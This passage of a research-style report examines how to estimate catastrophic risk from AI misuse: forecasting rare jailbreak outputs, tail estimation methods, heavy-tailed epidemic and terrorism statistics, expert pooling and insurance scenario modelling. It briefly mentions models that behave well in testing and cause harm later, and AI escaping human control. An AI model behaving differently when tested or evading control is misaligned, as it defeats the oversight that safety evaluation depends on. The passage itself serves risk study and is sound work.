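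Jones and colleagues also tried fitting a bell curve to all the requests, which lets typical requests influence the forecast. That approach underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method using only the top ten. A model's behaviour on typical requests therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour on the worst ones.

The overall risk depends on more than the highest probability, because many small probabilities can add up. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$ of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 requests to forecast this chance for deployments of up to 500,000 requests. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the bell curve. A factor of 20 is still a large error, but such a forecast could distinguish a one-in-a-million risk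 from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Its forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in three-quarters of cases. All the forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal break that assumption, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

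### Estimates without a single example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output even when nobody can find a request that produces one. ARC is mainly concerned with models that behave well in testing and cause harm later, rather than with misuse, but the estimation problem is the same. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC argues that searching for bad inputs will fail if they are rare enough.

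Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on three very small language models. They used a harmless event, in which the model's top choice for the next word or word fragment was one particular item. They selected cases with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they knew from running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to find the event by ordinary sampling.

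Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the event likely. Their main alternative split the numbers inside the model into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

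ARC still prefers methods that don't need an example. *Competing with sampling* explains why with a hypothetical case. An output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of all three is 1 in $10^{18}$. An analyst could estimate this from about 3 million samples by measuring each condition separately, while direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$. But the estimate depends completely on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million.

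In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates calculated from a network's weights without running the network. With about as much computing as a million ordinary samples would take, such a method could in some cases estimate a probability of 1 in 100 million to within 30%. But it works only for simple, untrained networks with random weights. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder, so it can't yet give a figure for any model that people use.

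### From a harmful answer to a large event

An answer causes harm only if someone acts on it and succeeds, and most attempts at a serious attack fail. Suppose a billion queries produce 100 harmful answers, 10 of them reach people who try to use them, and 5% of those attempts succeed. That gives an average of 0.5 successful attacks per billion queries. Some of those attackers would have succeeded without AI, so the number caused by AI is smaller. The calculation also doesn't include how many people each attack would kill.

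A high test score doesn't guarantee a useful answer, either. StrongREJECT's judge grades how convincing and specific an answer is, not whether it is correct. The keyword search by Jones and colleagues could count an answer that contains a serious mistake. A novice may be unable to tell correct instructions from convincing but wrong ones.

In another respect, an average over all users understates the danger. If a request has a 1-in-1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, someone who makes it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. The people most determined to cause harm are the most likely to keep asking, unless the company notices and blocks them.

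A tail estimate can therefore improve one input to a risk model. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, it could help estimate how many people AI makes capable of an attack, but not how many of them would want to try, whether a release would cause a large outbreak or how many people would die.

The estimate is more useful for some crimes than for others. For phishing, total harm may rise roughly in proportion to the number of harmful answers, so an average rate could be enough. A biological attack requires one capable person to get many correct answers in a row, and the rate per query isn't enough to calculate the chance of that.

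## How heavy tails and uncertain inputs affect both figures

Records of large attacks and epidemics are short. Whether expected harm or the chance of a large event is easier to estimate from them depends on how heavy the tail is and how far the threshold lies beyond the events on record.

### A mean that rests on rare events

Suppose that every event in some class kills at least 10,000 people, and that the probability of $x$ or more deaths is

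$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{10{,}000}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This is a *Pareto distribution*, the simplest kind of power law. The smaller the exponent $\alpha$, the heavier the tail. With $\alpha = 1.2$, events ten times as large are about 16 times as rare.

The mean is $10{,}000 \times \alpha/(\alpha - 1)$, or 60,000 deaths, although half of all events kill fewer than 18,000. Only 0.4% of events kill a million or more, but those events kill 6 million on average and account for 40% of the mean.

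A small sample will usually miss the largest events. If an analyst has records of 50 events, there is an 82% chance that none killed a million people, and samples without such an event average about 36,000 deaths per event. When a sample includes one, its average is typically too high, since a single event with 6 million deaths adds 120,000 to the average of 50 events. The sample mean is therefore right on average over many samples but too low in most of them.

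Fitting the whole distribution helps only partly. With 50 events, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.17. The table shows how much the results change when the exponent moves one standard error in each direction.

| | Exponent 1.03 | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean deaths per event | 343,000 | 60,000 | 37,000 |
| Chance of 100,000 or more | 9.3% | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| Chance of 1 million or more | 0.87% | 0.40% | 0.18% |
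| Chance of 100 million or more | 0.0076% | 0.0016% | 0.0003% |

The mean varies by a factor of nine, while the chance of 100,000 or more deaths varies by a factor of about two. But the chance of 100 million or more deaths varies by a factor of 23, so the chance of passing a threshold far out in the tail is even harder to estimate than the mean.

Estimates of a heavy-tailed mean improve very slowly with more data. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) report that the sample mean of a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.13 would need $10^{14}$ observations to become as reliable as the mean of 30 observations from a bell curve.

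The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less. When the exponent is exactly 1, events that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people contribute about 23,000 deaths to the mean. Events that kill between 100,000 and a million contribute the same amount, and so does every tenfold range after that, so the total grows without limit. With a smaller exponent, each range contributes more than the one below it.

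No event can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is always finite, but with such a heavy tail the mean depends mostly on the maximum possible number of deaths. With an exponent of 0.7, the mean is about 1.9 million deaths if the maximum is 8 billion, and about 500,000 if the maximum is 100 million. These figures count any event that would exceed the maximum as just reaching it. The chance of 100,000 or more deaths is 20% in both cases.

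### Historical epidemics

Evidence from past epidemics suggests a tail about this heavy. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated a tail equivalent to an exponent of 0.62, which would make the mean infinite if death tolls had no upper limit.

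They then capped the possible death toll at the world's population. Their method stretches the scale of deaths so that this cap lies at infinity, fits the tail on the stretched scale and converts the result back. This raised the mean from 4.9 million to 7 million deaths, because the fitted tail allows for epidemics larger than any in the records.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics. Artificial data from that distribution reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. Corral also found that the fitted power-law exponent rises with the cut-off for a "large" epidemic, as expected if the data are lognormal. The exponent would be stable under a true power law. A power law fit as well as the lognormal only for the 21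 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate also leaves it uncertain whether the mean is infinite. They estimate the reciprocal of the exponent at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. That is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the boundary for an infinite mean.

The dispute matters less for expected harm than it seems to. Corral's fitted distribution has a mean of about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more than the world's population. Capping deaths at that number lowers the mean to about 14 million, still twice Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. A finite mean can thus depend just as much on unobserved events as an infinite one, and both fits imply the plain average of 4.9 million is too low.

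Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had a known number of deaths. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and found a tail exponent of 0.71. This exponent describes the distribution of death rates, so it doesn't translate directly into total deaths.

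They also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. An epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–20 would occur about once in 91 years at the rate around 1918, and about once in 400 years at the rate of 2000–2019. Their 95% interval for the 400-year figure, 332 to 489 years, is narrow because it allows for errors in the historical records but not for the choice of distribution or for a change in the rate.

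The problem is clearer at a more extreme threshold. In a conference abstract on the same work, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity now has an average recurrence time of less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would be roughly 100 times as intense as the worst in their data. A simple extrapolation from the 1918 influenza, at once in 400 years, gives about once in 10,000 years if the exponent stays at 0.71 and about once in 35,000 if it is 1 beyond that point, and no historical record could show which is right.

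Righetti chose an average epidemic size from sources like these. Because their distributions have heavy tails, most of the averages fall from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million when epidemics with more than 100 million deaths are excluded. One of the sources, an adjusted version of Marani and colleagues' distribution, already cuts off its tail at a billion deaths.

In a lognormal distribution with Righetti's own range for deaths, epidemics above 100 million deaths contribute only about 3% of the mean. Forecasters in the related survey, especially the subject experts, gave some support for this low weight, because they considered human-caused epidemics of that size far less likely than the historical data imply. But an analyst who trusted the historical tail would get a much higher expected harm from the same chance of an epidemic.

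### Terrorist attacks

Terrorist attacks are closer to AI misuse in that people carry them out deliberately. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They asked how likely the record was to include at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count. They removed that attack, leaving a largest event of about 500 deaths, and fitted several tail models to the rest.

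| Assumed tail | Chance of at least one such attack in 40 years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law from 10 deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

A stretched exponential falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. The data couldn't distinguish between the three shapes, yet the answers differ threefold even at a threshold less than six times the largest remaining event. The choice of shape would matter far more for an attack that killed a million people.

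In this case the mean is easier to estimate than the chance of a very large attack. In the form used above, Clauset and Woodard's exponent is 1.4, give or take 0.1. (They quote 2.4, the exponent for the probability of an exact size, which is higher by 1.) For attacks that kill at least 10 people, raising the exponent from 1.3 to 1.5 lowers the mean from 43 deaths to 30 but cuts the chance that an attack kills 2,749 or more to a third of what it was.

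The advantage is fragile, because the exponent of 1.4 combines different kinds of attack. International attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, make up 12% of the database. Their exponent is about 0.93, which is low enough that their mean size would be infinite if there were no limit on size.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true chance of a catastrophe. They used six set-ups and simulated 1,000 records of 1,000 attacks for each. A 90% interval should contain the true chance about 90% of the time. It roughly did in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. An interval around a small chance can therefore be much too narrow even with 1,000 data points, and no comparable record of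 AI misuse exists.

In a second *Discussion* of the paper, White (2013) questioned whether history alone is useful for predicting such rare events. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a smooth pattern, so the frequency of much smaller attacks may be enough to estimate the chance of large ones. This is plausible if the same process produces both, but much less so for biological weapons, because someone who can't make a contagious virus usually causes no epidemic rather than a smaller one.

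Forecasting the chance of a large attack also requires a predictable number of attacks. In Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012–2021, the chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year and 64–94% with 10,000. If AI changed the number of attempts that much, it would affect the forecast more than the disagreement about the tail does.

### What a threshold probability leaves out

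Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that errors in a model do little damage to yes-or-no forecasts but a lot to estimates of actual losses. He concludes that a forecast can be accurate about the chance of a large event and still be a poor guide to the harm. His argument might seem to favour reporting the chance, but this conclusion is nearly the opposite.

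If event sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a reader can't assume a typical size for a catastrophe. The mean size of events above a threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$ times the threshold, however high it is, whereas under a bell curve most events above a high threshold are only a little larger than it. For a Pareto exponent $\alpha$ of 1.2, the mean is six times the threshold, so events with at least 10,000 deaths average 60,000 and events with at least a million average 6 million. For an exponent of 1.03, it is about 34 times the threshold.

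A hospital planner can use a threshold probability directly, so Taleb and colleagues overstate their case when they call such probabilities "essentially useless" for managing risk. But their reason, that insurers need the average loss beyond the threshold, supports publishing a mean size beside each threshold probability, even when that size is very uncertain.

With the same data, uncertainty about the exponent affects expected harm far more than the chance of a moderately large event. Suppose the exponent is equally likely to be 1.03, 1.2 or 1.37. The average expected harm is then about 147,000 deaths per event, more than twice the 60,000 for an exponent of 1.2. The chance of 100,000 or more deaths rises only from 6.3% to 6.6%. An analyst who enters only a best guess for the exponent will therefore understate expected harm but get the chance of a moderately large event about right.

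### An uncertain reproduction number

Using the average of an uncertain input can also make an outbreak look impossible. Suppose a new virus is equally likely to have a reproduction number $R$ of 0.5 or 1.5. The average is 1, and entering that in the equations gives no chance of take-off. But there is a 50% chance that $R$ is 1.5, and with even spread, an outbreak starting from one case then takes off 58% of the time. The true chance is therefore 29%.

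Using the average $R$ also underestimates expected cases. At $R = 1$, the mean number of cases in generation 10 is 1, but if $R$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the mean is about 29.

For larger values of $R$, uncertainty about $R$ can raise one figure and lower the other. The table compares a known $R$ of 3 with an $R$ that is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5.

| | R known to be 3 | R either 1.5 or 4.5 |
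|---|---|---|
| Chance of take-off from one case | 94% | 79% |
| Mean cases in generation 10, ignoring limits on population | 59,000 | 1.7 million |

The mean rises because growth compounds, so ten generations at $R = 4.5$ add far more cases than ten generations at $R = 1.5$ remove. The chance of take-off falls because it is already close to 100% at $R = 3$, so a higher $R$ can barely increase it, while a lower one reduces it a lot.

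Taleb and colleagues note that errors in a growth rate raise expected deaths on balance and make the tail heavier. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) describes how a growth rate with an ordinary distribution can produce a death toll with no defined mean. In reality, the limited population keeps the mean finite, but uncertainty about $R$ can still largely determine it.

An analyst should therefore calculate both figures for each possible value of $R$ and then average the results, rather than averaging $R$ first. The order matters most when the possible values fall on both sides of 1, as in Righetti's model, where experts disagreed about whether the viruses' $R$ was above 1.

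### Attackers who share a model

Uncertainty about the chance of an attack can also change the chance of several attacks without changing the expected number. Suppose the yearly chance is known to be 1%. Alternatively, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that it is 10% every year, and otherwise it is zero. Over ten years, the results are:

| | Known to be 1% a year | 10% a year with probability one in ten, otherwise zero |
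|---|---|---|
| Expected number of years with an attack | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Uncertainty lowers the chance of at least one attack and raises the chance of repeated attacks. If the first attack happens, it shows that the yearly chance is 10%, so an analyst should immediately expect more attacks.

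A newly released AI model could link many attackers in this way. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse it in a year, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the expected number of successes is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. The chance of five or more is about 1 in 13 million.

Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-100 chance that the model has a weakness that anyone can exploit. If it does, each attacker has a 1-in-100 chance of success; otherwise nobody succeeds. The expected number of successes is still 0.1. The chance of at least one falls to about 1%, but the chance of five or more also becomes about 1%.

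If each success killed 10,000 people, expected harm would be 1,000 deaths a year in both cases. Shared weaknesses would cut the chance of an incident with at least 10,000 deaths from 9.5% to 1%, but raise the chance of a year with at least 50,000 deaths from almost nothing to about 1%. So their effect on the chance of a "large event" depends on whether the threshold applies to one incident or to the year's total.

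Insurers face this problem when many customers rely on the same AI model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could cause losses for many firms at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that losses from a shared model's failure are not independent, and that a premium covering the worst case would exceed what any customer would plausibly pay. These analyses concern failures that harm the firms using AI, but a shared jailbreak or an unusually capable release would similarly make many attackers more likely to succeed at once.

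Attackers may also affect each other's willingness to try. Righetti notes that terrorism often comes in waves, and cites data showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A model that gives everyone the same fixed yearly chance of attempting an attack will miss such waves and usually underestimate the chance of a bad year.

### Pooling experts' estimates

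With so little data, most estimates of AI misuse risk rely on experts, and the rule for combining their answers can change a small probability more than tenfold. The simplest rules are the mean and the median. Another is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. To combine five experts' estimates, an analyst multiplies their odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

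Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.26% |
| The lowest answer becomes 0.00001% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| The highest answer becomes 40% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 0.32% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

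The choice of average became the main point of dispute over Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, which concerns AI systems escaping human control, not misuse. Bates combined experts' probabilities for a chain of steps and found about a one-in-three chance that the risk is below 1% and an 8% chance that it is above 35%. The essay's headline figure, a geometric mean of odds, was 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65%, about six times as high.

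Critics objected that 1.6% is the wrong number for someone deciding how to act. The virus whose $R$ is either 0.5 or 1.5 shows why. Its chance of take-off is either zero or 58%. The geometric mean of those is zero, but an outbreak would happen 29% of the time, so anyone who bet against it at long odds would lose money. When the answers describe different ways the world might be, the actual probability is their ordinary mean, weighted by how likely each one is.

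The geometric mean makes more sense when the answers are several attempts to measure the same thing. If the right answer is 1% and experts tend to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their answers might be 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of these is 1%, while the ordinary mean is 3.7%. Bates thought there were reasonable arguments for both rules, but that both discard the most useful information, the spread of the answers.

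Even among experts, though, the geometric mean of odds can give a risk report figures that don't add up. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a biological catastrophe at 10% and of a cyber catastrophe at 0.1%, and another says the reverse. Both rule out the two happening together, so both put the chance of either at 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1% for each catastrophe but 10.1% for either. Ordinary means give 5.05% for each, which adds up to 10.1%.

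The difference between the ordinary mean and the geometric mean also grows with each uncertain input that a model multiplies. If experts' answers for one input are 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 3.7 times the geometric mean. For the product of two independent inputs of this kind, it is about 14 times the geometric mean, and for six it is more than 2,000 times.

The MIT survey reported means of its experts' answers, while Righetti's review reported medians. A reader would need the individual answers to compare the two using the same measure.

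Averaging the experts' expected deaths is the natural way to estimate expected harm, but one expert whose distribution has a very heavy tail will dominate the average.

### Loss distributions for AI catastrophes

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to build estimates for catastrophes that have never happened. Its starting point is an American exercise in which the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. The proposal is to do the same for AI, repeatedly and for several kinds of risk:

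1. One team writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how often such an event would happen and the average loss if it did.
3. Analysts multiply the two numbers for each scenario, add the results to those for catastrophes that have already occurred, and publish the scenarios with their estimates.
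4. The team writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

An analyst who relies only on past events leaves out scenarios that people can imagine but haven't yet seen. Suppose one such scenario has a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000 and an average loss of $10 trillion. Including it raises expected harm by $1 billion a year and could raise the reported yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss from zero to about 0.01%. Both figures will still be too low if the analyst has missed other scenarios.

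Publishing each scenario's frequency and mean severity would give readers more information than the total alone, but not a full exceedance curve, because the loss within each scenario could vary widely around its mean.

*Dark Speculation* also excludes the heaviest tails by assuming that the average loss and the higher moments, such as the variance, are finite. A power law with an exponent below 2 has infinite variance, so the fitted distributions for both epidemics and terrorist attacks would violate this assumption. The paper's formula for the precision of the mean severity, which divides the variance by the number of events, would then give no usable answer.

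It is also optimistic in assuming that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If they all underestimate how an AI-enabled attack would spread, more rounds won't correct them. A very specific scenario has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so the underwriters must in effect estimate a wider class of similar events. The analysts must make sure that these classes don't overlap.

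Trout and colleagues also call for insurers and risk modellers to develop catastrophe scenarios for AI. They argue that ordinary insurance statistics will always lag behind, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. Insurers could use tests of current systems as a partial substitute for records of past losses. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in this approach. Old data is still a real problem, because losses recorded in 2024 are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a model released two years later.

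They also warn that direct damage may be a small part of the total. A catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. An analyst who counted only the direct damage would understate expected harm many times over and wrongly place the event below a trillion-dollar threshold.
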